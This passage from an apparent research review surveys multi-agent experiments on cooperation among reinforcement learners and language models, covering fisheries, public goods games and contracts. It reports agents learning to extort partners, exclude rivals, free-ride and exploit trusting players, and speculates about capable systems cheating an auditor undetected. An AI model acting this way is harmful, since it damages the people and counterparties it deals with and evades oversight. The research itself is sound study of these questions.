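These results also suggest asking whether cooperating or defecting is harder in a real situation before predicting what more capable systems will do there. Making phantom restaurant bookings is easy, while getting rival booking systems to stop making them is hard, so greater capability might increase cooperation, as it did in Wolfpack. Cheating an auditor without getting caught is harder than filing honest accounts, so greater capability might increase cheating, as it increased aggression in Gathering. The payoffs alone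 would not reveal this difference, since Leibo and colleagues found prisoner's dilemmas in both games when they matched cooperative and aggressive agents against each other and tabulated their scores.

### Learning to empty the orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put larger groups into a game where the apples could run out for good. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of producing an apple if more than four are close by, and a 1 per cent chance if there are only one or two. If there are none, nothing grows there again until the game restarts. Players again had a beam, which removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps.

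An agent playing alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 games, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. In the second, they became good at finding and collecting apples, and the orchard collapsed. At the worst point, they stripped it bare about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random. Perolat and colleagues write that "too-competent agents" can end up depleting the commons.

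The harvest recovered from about the 1,500th game and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to knock each other out of the game with the beam, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful too, rather than to harvest less. Because some agents were always out, fewer were harvesting at any time and the apples could grow back fast enough. When the researchers removed the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the game ended.

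The agents became less willing to cooperate as their joint payoff rose. Judged by total harvest alone, they would seem to have learned to cooperate, so Perolat and colleagues also measured how equally the agents shared the harvest, how late in the game they were still finding apples, and how much time they spent out of action. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group would have earned the most if seven of its members had not used it.

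Exclusion also produced something like property. In one experiment, only one agent in twelve had a beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams and the map had walled areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an area took most of the harvest for a long time. On a map where one area was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Lobster fishers and other human groups also divide shared resources into territories.

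Trivedi and colleagues cite this experiment in arguing that competing AI systems can ruin a resource they share, and they add that higher capability may make this worse by speeding up exploitation. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Perolat and colleagues' main result compares the same agents at different stages of training, and the damage was greatest midway through. The agents also couldn't talk, bargain or appeal to anyone, as people usually do to settle such problems. A more capable system would have those options, but the experiment doesn't show that it would use them.

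### Unfamiliar partners

In both experiments, agents played with the partners they had trained with. Such agents may do badly with new partners, like the self-driving cars that could handle one another but not assertive human drivers.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for this problem. Developers can train a group of agents in a game for as long as they like. The test then places them, with no further learning, among unfamiliar agents. Some tests include only a few unfamiliar agents, to see whether the group still cooperates, while others make them the majority, so that the tested agents have to adapt to their conventions. The score is the tested agents' average reward, scaled on most tests so that a random player gets 0 and an agent trained specifically for that test gets 1.

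The researchers tried three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and in a "prosocial" version that rewarded each agent for the group's average earnings. In some games, including a stag hunt, prosocial agents did as well as selfish ones in training but much worse in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators and had not learned to protect themselves, so defectors took advantage of them. Prosocial agents also scored lower overall. But in Clean Up, where berries grow only if someone gives up harvesting time to clean a river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Strangers generally earned more when playing with prosocial agents.

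Rewarding agents for cooperation, the obvious form of special training, was not enough either. Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents would need to balance selfishness and generosity depending on whom they met.

One comparison comes close to testing the effect of general ability. V-MPO, then among the best algorithms on many single-player benchmarks, beat the other two in competitive games, but all three performed about equally in games of mixed motives. This is what one would expect if progress on ordinary tasks helps with winning more than with cooperating. The evidence is weak, though, because *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reports a different ranking. A simpler algorithm came first there, probably because the researchers had added a component that evens out rewards of very different sizes.

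The second version had more than 50 games and 250 tests. In several groups of games, including one where players cook together, the trained agents scored close to random with new partners. In one cooking test, a player acting at random did better than all of them because it kept out of its skilled partners' way. Scores could also be misleadingly high. In Coins, a game in which two players can each collect coins at the other's expense, every algorithm seemed to do well, but only because random play scores so badly there. When the researchers watched the agents, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

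Agapiou and colleagues used standard methods with limited tuning and warned against treating the scores as the best each method could do. But they showed that ordinary reinforcement learning, run for a billion steps, often fails to produce agents that cooperate with strangers.

### Learners that shape each other

Other researchers studied why learners keep defecting even in repeated games, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that ordinary learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defected continuously. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced agents that considered how their own moves would change what their opponent learned. To the researchers' surprise, these agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

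These methods had drawbacks. Some had to assume that the opponent followed a particular learning rule, which is wrong if the opponent is also trying to influence the learner. Others divided the agents into "naive" ones that learned quickly and "meta" ones that learned slowly and observed the naive agents' progress. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary training could also produce cooperation if the partners were varied enough.

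The Google researchers had their learners play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, whose five random numbers set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Learners could see the whole history of the game but were not told which kind of partner they had.

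The researchers used two training methods and ran each ten times from different random starting points. The first, A2C, is a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The second trains a network to predict entire games, including the partner's moves, and then favours actions that lead to good results when the network simulates the next 15 rounds. Neither method gave any reward for cooperating, but the learners came to cooperate with one another under both.

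Either of two changes to the training produced mutual defection instead. In one, learners trained only against another learner. In the other, they still met varied partners, but the researchers told them at the start of each game either the exact probabilities of the partner's fixed strategy or that the partner was a learner. Weis and colleagues attribute the difference to a sequence of three steps, which they reproduced one at a time.

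The first step is adapting during a game. A learner that doesn't know its partner's random strategy has to infer it from the partner's moves and adjust. Training against such partners taught the network to do this within a single game without changing its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

The second step is that an agent which adapts can be extorted. Weis and colleagues froze an agent from the first step and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to steer the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described strategies of this kind in 2012, and one that works with these payoffs looks like this:

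| Result of the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the partner defected | 30% |
| Only the extorter defected | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

A partner who always defects soon earns 0 a round. One who always cooperates earns about 0.43, the most anyone can earn over a long game against this rule, while the extorter earns about 1.29. The partner's best response is therefore to accept a third of what the extorter earns. In the experiment, the extorter trained with A2C earned about 1.25 a round, so its partner can't have earned more than 0.5. The extorter trained with the second method earned about 0.9.

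In the third step, two extorters meet. Each pressures the other to cooperate and adapts to the other's pressure, so both cooperate more as the game goes on. Training reinforces this change because more cooperative games bring both players more reward. The rise in cooperation depends on the players adapting. If both followed the rule in the table without adjusting, each would insist on three times the other's payoff. Only a payoff of 0 for each satisfies both demands, so they would end in mutual defection.

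This also explains the two failures. Learners trained without varied partners had no incentive to learn to adapt during a game. When learners were given their partner's type from the start, they didn't need to infer it, so their partners had much less opportunity to steer them.

The third step was less reliable than the overall result. When the researchers tested it on its own with A2C, some pairs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into mutual defection, depending on the starting point. The researchers also searched for the best A2C training settings for each experiment, so a developer who used other settings might see less cooperation.

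### Was the cooperation automatic?

The best argument that cooperation arose automatically is that each learner tried only to increase its own reward, using ordinary methods. Weis and colleagues point out that large language models already learn in context and train on very varied material, which they see as a scalable path to cooperation. On that view, adaptability is a general ability that comes with progress in AI, and cooperation follows from it.

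But the ability to adapt was not enough to produce cooperation. Agents that knew their partners' types could respond well to each fixed strategy, yet they still defected against one another. Network size can't explain why some runs ended in cooperation and others in defection, because they all used the same kind of network and the same game. The results differed because of the agents' partners and what the agents knew about them, both of which the researchers had chosen.

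Other training choices may matter as much. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that when a population plays repeated games, differences in how fast its members learn can determine whether they all end up defecting or cooperating almost optimally. Developers set learning speeds mostly for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

More capable networks might even lose the cooperation that Weis and colleagues found. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so backward induction gives a selfish player who knows this a reason to defect throughout. The researchers treat 100 rounds as a good enough substitute for an endless game because their networks were small. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, but the researchers did not test this.

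The learners also came to cooperate only with partners that made cooperation worthwhile. Partway through training, they were already defecting heavily against fixed strategies that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. Defecting every time is the best response to a partner who always cooperates, so an agent with these skills would exploit a trusting person or simple program that never retaliated.

Finally, the third step needs both sides to keep learning. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights when they release it, though the model still adapts within a conversation. A company that trained its own agent against such a model would repeat the second step, in which one side learns to extort and the other can only adapt. The model could not learn to resist extortion until its developer retrained it against such agents.

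## Language models sharing resources and funding public goods

Reinforcement learners that start with no knowledge have to discover that an orchard can run out. A language model can read the rules of the game, and its training text covers overfishing, fairness and game theory. In experiments, larger language models are better at sustaining a shared resource, but reasoning models contribute less to public goods. These findings seem to conflict partly because they come from different games.

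### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put five copies of the same language model in charge of a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every fisher privately decides how much to catch, then learns what everyone took and can discuss it with the others. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. The simulation, called GovSim, has two other versions that use the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and for factories polluting a river.

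The fishers can keep the lake full by taking 10 tons each per month, which gives each of them 120 tons in a year. If they empty it in the first month, they average 20 tons each.

Even a selfish fisher can gain by holding back. If the other four always take 10 tons, a fisher who takes 11 leaves 49 tons in the lake, which grow to only 98. For the lake to refill after the next month, that fisher can then take only 8, and so catches 19 tons over two months instead of 20. A selfish fisher gains from overfishing if the others make up for it by catching less, or if the game is about to end. Otherwise, a selfish fisher who trusts the others should hold back too. In a single round of a public goods game, contributing nothing always earns more. GovSim therefore mostly tests whether a model foresees the regrowth and can agree on a limit with the others, and more capable models should do better at this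 whatever their goals.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average catch per fisher (tons or equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
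| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The most powerful models of the time did best, though even GPT-4o failed in nearly half its runs. Of the two Llama models, the one with 70 billion parameters collapsed as quickly as the one with 8 billion.

To find out why, Piatti and colleagues tested the models on separate skills, with 150 questions for each. Scores on choosing a sustainable catch when deciding alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' fisheries survived. Scores on working out the sustainable limit while also having to guess what the others would do accounted for 82 per cent. The models differed in many other ways, so these comparisons can't prove that the skills caused the survival. No model deciding alone chose a sustainable catch more than 30 per cent of the time. The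 better models relied heavily on talking to one another, and they overused the resource by 22 per cent more when the researchers removed the discussions.

The researchers also tried a hint based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this hint, fisheries survived four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units.

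This sentence makes the agent consider everyone's behaviour and gives it the sustainable limit, which many models couldn't calculate. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses the simulation to test ways of coordinating agents, leaves the hint out because it supplies the reasoning that agents should produce themselves. Many of the weaker models held back once they knew the limit, so the improvement suggests that they often lacked competence more than willingness.

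Cooperation was also fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch fell from 66 to 35. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Later tests of the fishery

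*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as before. It also tested the large model DeepSeek-V3, which kept fish in the lake for 12 months in every run and caught 119.4 of the possible 120 tons per fisher. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the hint, but caught the full 120 tons with it.

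The most revealing experiment replaced the fish with rubbish, which five housemates had to remove, at some personal sacrifice, before it made the house unlivable. The mathematics was the same as in the fishery, yet almost every model succeeded. GPT-4o-mini lasted the full 12 months, as did Llama-2-13B, which had failed in the first month of the fishery even with the hint. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they had never done with the fish. If small models failed in the fishery only because they couldn't handle the mathematics, they should have failed here too. One possible explanation is that training text contains better advice about sharing chores than about sharing a lake. Another is that a careless first guess does less damage in the rubbish version.

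Curvo and colleagues then mixed models of different ability:

| Fishers | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 |

GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, before the agents could talk, and cut its catch when the others objected. The stronger models sometimes caught less than their share so that the lake could recover, but a selfish agent could take advantage of this restraint. With one careless partner, four DeepSeek-V3 agents saved the fishery in every run, while four GPT-4-turbo agents never did. The DeepSeek-V3 group still caught less, averaging 96 tons per fisher compared with 119 when all five agents were DeepSeek-V3.

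More recent models still fail at versions of this game. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models in a harsher fishery, where each agent needs 7 tons a month and starves if its catch and savings fall short. The table shows how often all five agents survived 12 rounds when they could talk but not make binding rules.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
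|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 0 of 5 runs | Sonnet: 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Nano: 4 of 5 | Mini: 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Flash: 3 of 5 | 122B: 3 of 5 |
| Mistral | Small 4: 3 of 5 | Large 3: 0 of 5 |

The larger model did better in two model families, the same in one and worse in another. With five runs per model, most of these differences could be due to chance. The models also failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and destroyed the fishery in less than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but on average more than three of its five agents starved because they caught too little from a healthy lake. GPT-5.4 Mini was the safest. Its agents each took exactly the 7 tons they needed, which left 30 per cent of the sustainable catch in the lake.

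The results show that newer models don't necessarily cooperate well. But the models tested are mostly the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, so the strongest models of 2026 might behave differently.

Rehm also tested the effect of reasoning in a scenario where a lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. The agents could propose rules as computer code and vote on them. Nobody starved in one run out of 40 without extended reasoning, compared with 11 with it. Rehm notes that this contradicts reports that reasoning makes models less cooperative.

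But all eleven groups succeeded by removing members, which helped those who stayed at the expense of those who left, so it wasn't a Pareto improvement. When Rehm instead gave the group a reserve of 100 tons at the start, 11 of 40 runs also succeeded without extended reasoning, and all five agents stayed in ten of them. Reasoning didn't help every model either. Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 10.4 rounds on average without it and 2.8 with it.

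### Contributing to a common pot

In GovSim, thinking ahead gives even a selfish agent a reason to take less. The incentives are less favourable to cooperation in the 15-round, seven-player public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used. In each round, every agent joined either an institution that allowed rewards and punishments or a group without sanctions, each with its own pot. Members of the institution could spend a token to add one token to another member's earnings or take three away. Agents couldn't talk, and the software reshuffled their identification numbers every round, so none could build a reputation.

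The table shows average results per agent per round. The third column is what an agent would have earned if nobody had punished anyone.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Earnings without punishment | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 47.5 | 37.0 |
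| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 43.2 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than any of the conventional models. The clearest example is o1-mini, which contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions and declined towards zero as the game went on. People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the experiment that this one copies, about as much as Llama.

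o3-mini is harder to fit into this story. OpenAI lets users choose how much effort this model puts into reasoning, and its contributions rose with effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57. Changing a setting on one model isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1-mini with Llama, since those two models differ in almost everything. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept contributing about half its tokens whatever the others did, which is closer to rigidity than to greed. At high effort it swung between contributing a lot and contributing almost nothing. The high-effort result comes from a single run, so the last step of the rise could be chance.

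Higher contributions also didn't make o3-mini's groups richer. Their average earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens as effort rose, probably because of punishment. Each agent starts a round with 20 tokens to invest and 20 to spend on sanctions, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. Average earnings without punishment are therefore 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution. Rewards don't change the total, because one agent gains what another spends. Each token spent on punishment removes four from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target. GPT-4o rarely punished, and its earnings match the formula almost exactly. At high effort, o3-mini earned over 10 tokens less per agent per round than the formula gives, and less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

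The published earnings make sense only if agents received the second 20 tokens in both groups. o1-mini spent 72 per cent of its rounds in the group without sanctions and still averaged 39.8 tokens. Without the second 20 tokens in those rounds, it could have averaged at most about 29. Punishment therefore explains GPT-4o-mini's low earnings better than a lack of those tokens does.

### Six games with and without reasoning

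Li and Shirado compared conventional models with reasoning models from the same developers in six one-shot games, with 100 trials of each. Three of the games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, a player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who receives double. In their public goods game, four players each keep or contribute 100 points, and the pot doubles before they split it.

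| Model | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

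The reasoning version was less cooperative in every game and every model family, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected without explicit reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with explicit reasoning. The gap between developers was as wide as the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Affonso also found large differences between developers in repeated games.

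Li and Shirado also made the same model, GPT-4o, reason for longer, so differences in training can't explain the results. When the model had to write out 15 steps before deciding, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. Most of the fall came within the first five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58 per cent. This is the best evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation in a given model. The reduction can be small, though, as in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where users can also switch reasoning on and off.

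The other three games measure whether a player will give up points to punish unfairness. In one, the model sees one player take points from another and can spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and o1 in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its conventional one, but the results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 punished the taker in all 100 trials, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. Less punishment isn't always worse, given its effect on earnings in the seven-player game.

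In the repeated public goods game that mixed GPT-4o and o1, GPT-4o cooperated less over time in response to o1's free-riding, while o1 cooperated more than it had at the start. GPT-4o's decline was larger than o1's increase. In groups with two of each model, the cooperation rate started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50.

### What the fall in cooperation could mean

One interpretation, suggested by Li and Shirado, is that developers train models to reflect people's prosocial values, and reasoning then pulls the models towards individual gain. They trace this to techniques developed for beating experts at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but that explanation is speculative. They also compare it to a human pattern in which people give spontaneously but become greedy when they deliberate, and that pattern has not held up well. The points in these games are also of no use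 to the model. A model that maximises its own points has taken the score as its objective, which doesn't necessarily mean that it has selfish goals elsewhere.

A second possibility is that reasoning models treat the game as a textbook problem. Developers train them on many questions that have one correct answer, and the standard game theory answer here is to contribute nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts begin by telling the agent that it is playing a public goods game. In the models whose cooperation declined, 36 per cent of the explanations for contributions appealed to equilibrium or rational self-interest, compared with 4 per cent in the models that became more cooperative. But a model's stated explanation may not match how it reached its decision. Li and Shirado's prompts don't name the game, and o1 still contributed in only 20 per cent of trials, though it could have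 recognised the game from its payoffs.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried to disguise the game as a community project in which members make investments. In a single run, free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 per cent of decisions, while Llama cooperated as much as before. The new wording also told agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, and asked them to think about what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success", so it is unclear whether the disguise or this encouragement made the difference. The wording still explained the multiplier and the equal division, so a model could have recognised the game anyway.

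Tests on newer models are evidence against a crude version of the textbook explanation, in which a model answers "defect" in any such game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a harmony game, where each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. All three cooperated every time, while the conventional models in the same study did not. The reasoning models also responded more strongly to their partner's strategy. A good game theory student would do the same, so the results don't show whether the models were solving an exercise or acting as they would in a real situation.

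The best-supported explanation is that the prompts don't specify what the model should try to achieve. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal. Li and Shirado told their models that "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" were all uncertain. A person who plays for money knows what the money is worth to them, but these prompts leave open whether a model should maximise its own points, the group's points or something else. When GPT-4o broke the decision into steps, one of its chains filled in the missing goal, beginning with clarifying the objective and ending with ensuring self-interest.

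In a separate test by Rehm, agents voted on a rule that would remove them from a fishery that could no longer feed everyone. With no added instruction, they accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The models were the same eight as before, so the change came from the stated goal rather than from their capability or training.

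The textbook explanation and the missing-goal explanation can both be right, because a model given no goal may act on the one that textbooks assume. Researchers could separate lack of competence from lack of willingness by giving a reasoning model the same public goods game under different instructions. If it contributed nothing when told to maximise its own points and everything when told to maximise the group's, it would clearly understand the game, and its behaviour with no instruction would reflect a default that developers could change. Li and Shirado cite earlier work in which language models became more cooperative when the prompt stated such preferences.

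Every model tested in the two public goods studies dates from early 2025 or before, and developers have since changed how models reason and how they train them. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defected in one-shot games, so the high cooperation rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash may be specific to one generation of models. Deployed agents will also usually have a goal, often a selfish one. For example, a company will tell its purchasing agent to get the best price.

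## Whether capable models use repetition, reputation and contracts

An agent with a selfish goal should defect in a one-shot dilemma, but it may cooperate if the rules give cooperation a higher payoff. It first has to notice that the rules have changed which choice is better for it, and then act on that.

Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to test whether language models can do this. They told each model to maximise its own points, which settles a question the earlier public goods experiments left open. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma described earlier, and a three-player public goods game in which each player keeps or contributes one point and contributions are multiplied by 1.5. The prompts didn't name the games and gave the actions neutral labels, to make it harder for a model to recite a textbook answer.

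The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both on a low reasoning setting; Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models; GPT-4o; and the smaller Qwen3-30B. Each played with itself and with every other model, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

The newer models defected in the unmodified games. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of them, but contributed to the public good in only about a fifth of its decisions. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B defected too, so reasoning at the moment of choice can't be the whole cause of the defection. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train conventional models partly on text that reasoning models produced.

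### How the rules change what pays

A cooperation mechanism is an addition to a game that makes cooperation pay. CoopEval has four.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. With these prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a chance of at least 50 per cent gives a selfish player reason to keep cooperating with a partner who retaliates.

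In the reputation setting, each player gets a new, randomly chosen partner every round, so it can't retaliate directly against a partner who defected. Instead, it can look up how its new partner has treated others. One version shows only the partner's own past rounds. A fuller version also shows the past rounds of the partner's earlier partners, which matters in theory because a partner who defected may have been punishing someone else's defection.

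A mediator plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If A delegates, B gets 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself.

A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. The prisoner's dilemma then looks like this:

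| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 1 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The contract's payment raises A's score for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 2, and lowers the score for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 1. A therefore scores more by cooperating, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 point would be enough, because defecting never gains a player more than 1 point in this game. If both cooperate, the two payments cancel out, so the contract doesn't change their scores.

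Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can work in principle. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each mechanism creates an equilibrium that produces the preferred outcome, though repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. In the proof, players follow an agreed plan and return to the old equilibrium as soon as anyone departs from it.

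But defecting every time remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, since a player gains nothing by accepting a contract that the others will reject. The theorem shows that players can reach a good outcome if they all expect it, but only experiments can show whether models do. CoopEval's procedure was demanding: each player had to propose a mediator or contract, the group voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to use the winning one.

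### What the models earned

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 100 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
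| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

The trust game column is less impressive than it looks because it shows only how often investors chose to invest. The joint payoff is 20 whenever they do, whether or not the partner shares.

Contracts did best, and they were the only mechanism that worked well in the three-player public goods game. There, 94 per cent of the contracts that models proposed made contributing the best choice. One good proposal was often enough, and all the players usually accepted the contract that won the vote.

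Newer models used these tools better than older or smaller ones. With a mediator available, GPT-4o scored 24 and Qwen3-30B 58, while the other four scored between 76 and 87. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the dominant choice and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Reasoning made little difference, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 87 with it and 85 without.

Contracts also gave players a new way to exploit each other, because they can transfer points to a player who has done nothing to earn them. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had kept their money. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. These averages vary a lot between the three runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude could be overly nice under contracts.

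Reputation was the weakest mechanism. In the first round, when nobody had a record, most models free-rode or undercut in at least half of their choices in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. After that, they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so cooperation went unrewarded. Results were worse with the fuller record, which in theory should help. Cooperation also rose when the researchers lowered the chance of another round, although players who care about future partners should then cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models don't handle long records well. They also note that a few defectors can harm everyone's interactions when partners keep changing.

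Agents in open markets will often deal with strangers. An agent that cooperates well with a regular supplier may not do so with customers it meets only once, even if those customers have reviews.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. It starts with equal numbers of each model and runs for 1,000 steps. In the unmodified games, the other models exploited GPT-4o's cooperation and displaced it, and the average fell from 7 to 2. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the average rose to nearly 100, because models that often defected or failed to delegate earned less and lost users, and the models that remained could work together. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation.

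The result is encouraging, but the simulation selects among six existing models and assumes that someone has already set up the mechanism. The software also enforced every contract, so no player could sign one and then refuse to pay.

### Contributing at zero risk

A model may cooperate under a mechanism because it understands the incentives, or because it usually cooperates in similar-looking games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* separates these explanations by changing the incentives in a collective-risk game and testing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

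Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a chance, known to the players, that a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings. Each player's fair share is 2 units a round, or 20 in total.

| Chance of catastrophe if the pool falls short | Expected payoff if everyone pays the fair share | Expected payoff if nobody pays |
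|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 |

A group that cares about money should pay nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and the fair share when it is above. At a 10 per cent risk, a cautious player might still want to pay. At zero risk, neither caution nor concern for the others is a reason to contribute, because the money protects nobody.

The study tested five models that a company might plausibly deploy in large numbers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20. When copies of one model played together, four of the five paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero.

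The prompt's wording could have caused this. The standard prompt told players that the group "must" reach the target, hinted twice at an equal split and never stated what a player should want. Neutral wording didn't change the pattern. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own final cash mattered, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then followed the strategy recommended in the table, contributing little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

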